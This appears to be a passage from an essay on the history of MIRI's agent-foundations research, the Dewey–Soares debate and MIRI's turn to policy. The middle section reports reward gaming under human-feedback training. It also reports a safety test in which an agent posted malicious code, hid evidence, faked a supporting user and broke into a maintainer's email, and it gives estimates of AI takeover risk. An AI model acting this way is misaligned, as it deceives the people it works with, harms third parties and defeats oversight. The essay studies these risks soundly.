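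Someone can accept the incidental argument and still prefer other research. The other three arguments, as Rice and Manheim state them, imply that this research is the top priority, because each includes the claim that nobody can align advanced AI without it. MIRI's staff mostly relied on deconfusion, and Demski also expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from an exact theory. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction argument, although it seemed to them that some critics, including Dewey, were answering it. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, did make that argument.

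Their distinctions explain some of the confusion between Dewey and Soares. Dewey's 25% is about a complete theory that applies to actual AI systems. Soares was mostly defending clearer thinking, which might help even if no theory ever described a neural network. This more modest goal is open to an objection from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who argued that loose theories become unreliable when people build several more layers of theory or engineering on them. He expected MIRI's theories to remain loose.

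Rice and Manheim ended by recommending work on several approaches at once, a position they thought most people in the debate already accepted. That recommendation does not settle how large MIRI's share should be, which was the question Open Philanthropy faced. It also assumes that the research does no harm. Dai had argued that decision theory was useful for understanding how AI systems might fail, but he said he had stopped working on it partly because it risked making AI more capable.

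### Deep learning and human feedback

Dewey and the 2016 advisers were right to take deep learning seriously as the route to advanced AI. Developers now train leading systems partly on human feedback, a method Christiano helped invent at OpenAI. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. By 2018 Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory. He added that they were not supposed to, because the theories were meant to reduce confusion.

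But feedback of this kind has not solved alignment. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported on lectures in Toronto that November where Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it a temporary fix. It rewards a system for getting a high score, not for helping people, and systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a maintainer of the software got in the way, the agent hid evidence, created a second agent to pose as a user and support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

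Soares had described these kinds of failure to Dewey. The score diverges from the intended goal, and the system benefits from misleading people. The example also shows a limit of Christiano's earlier argument. An agent that invents a supporter to win someone over presumably has some idea that the person would object, so a rough understanding of people is not enough unless training makes the system act on it. The example is a weaker test of Dewey's proposal, because he wanted people to approve a system's reasoning as well as its results.

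Christiano opened the lectures by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He meant a situation where AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

In an interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. By Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading to help with the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems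 will find the solution themselves.

Christiano, the leading advocate of the rival approach, is therefore far from confident that it will work. This does not show that MIRI's research would have done better. If AI advances as fast as he fears, slow theoretical work is at a greater disadvantage than most research. The failures he described also involve goals, grading and oversight, which are closer to value specification, corrigibility and MIRI's second agenda than to the logic of self-trust or probabilities for unproved mathematics. Dewey had criticised only highly reliable agent design, and saw outside interest in value specification and corrigibility as a point in their favour. Dewey's expectation that weaker systems would give some warning has held up so far, but on Christiano's timetable researchers may have little time to act on that warning.

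### MIRI after 2017

MIRI also lost confidence in its technical research. When it began its programming-based work in 2017, it still shared Christiano's hope that research could solve the problem, though not his methods. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that both the new work and agent foundations aimed at deconfusion, which he defined as being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. To illustrate, he wrote that at ten he was as confused about infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700, but by 20 he no longer was, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had found.

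The same post announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares thought it would be safe to publish an alignment idea similar to interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation and makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster. But an idea like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, might help people build dangerous systems sooner. He did not think anyone could reliably tell the two kinds of idea apart in advance. MIRI's researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

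He expected the policy to make hiring and fundraising harder and to reduce useful criticism from outside, but donors continued to support MIRI. MIRI told them in its fundraiser that by the end of 2019 it had eight more research staff than two years earlier.

A year later, the new research stopped being MIRI's main effort. Progress had been too slow given how soon Soares thought general AI might arrive, and he admitted in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that he did not know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other people's proposals.

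The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year belonged to the older programme. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Kosoy and Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. Both continue the 2014 agenda's work on understanding agents that are part of their world.

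By April 2024 MIRI had made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes this to growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hope for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development for many years. The agent foundations team left at the end of June. Yudkowsky and Soares had sponsored the team, but no longer expected such work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with separate funds, and decided against both. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that reaching this decision had taken up much of that year's research time.

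A reader of the announcement asked why MIRI, which wanted to halt AI, would drop research that a halt would make time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. The staff member thought it was good that the research existed. Dewey had held a similar view in 2017, but he thought someone should fund the research.

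At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven people, a governance team that had drafted an international agreement, and a small amount of technical alignment research. Its main project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the world must stop the race to superintelligence. In the discussion of its fundraiser, a MIRI employee, giving a personal view, called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

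A critic in that discussion thought deep learning should have changed MIRI's case more, and quoted Clara Collier's review of the book. Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has admitted was a mistake, and that he had reached the same conclusions about them as about the hand-coded systems he once imagined. Yet today's models learn from human writing and might absorb human values from it. Duncan Sabien of MIRI answered that the case had never depended on how an AI was designed. He argued that any system able to do what people most want from AI would be very hard to make safe, and that people understand a trained system even less than one built by hand.

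This fits the 2014 agenda, which was neutral about design, but an argument that applies to every design gives little guidance on which research would help with a particular one. Even if Sabien is right about the danger, Dewey could still be right that a theory of ideal agents would do little to make a neural network safe.

### Agent foundations outside MIRI

Former MIRI staff and others have kept the research going. Demski and two colleagues wrote their 2025 paper on trust between an agent and its successors after the team had left MIRI. Iliad's *Announcing* invited applications for a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series on the mathematics of agency. The organisers planned for about 35 people and a programme that included decision theory and logical induction.

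Later in 2026, thirty people attended a seminar on alignment theory in a Bohemian chateau, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers' account, argues that researchers still cannot state the central problem of alignment satisfactorily, and that funders favour projects with visible results within months. According to a participant, the organisers once stopped the event to tell people they were focusing too much on presentable output.

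The organisers also argue that AI can now help with the research, which MIRI could not have argued in 2014. AI systems have become very good at well-specified problems such as technical mathematics, and Demski found that Claude 4.8 made it possible to keep making progress in a way that felt new. If AI can do more of the proving, people can spend their time finding the right questions, which Yudkowsky had always considered the more important part. But people will still have to recognise a good answer, and builders of AI will have to use it in time. Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, which is encouraging for the organisers but doesn't show whether either difficulty can be overcome. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January.

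A new safety organisation, AIXI Labs, may come closer to producing the evidence that Dewey wanted. Dellago announced that it would use AIXI and related theory to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous, and would develop prototypes of safety measures. Dewey wrote in 2017 that attempts to apply complete theories of reasoning to AI systems were most likely to make him more confident in MIRI's approach. If one of AIXI Labs' prototypes prevents a fault in a system that people use, it will be the kind of example he could not find.
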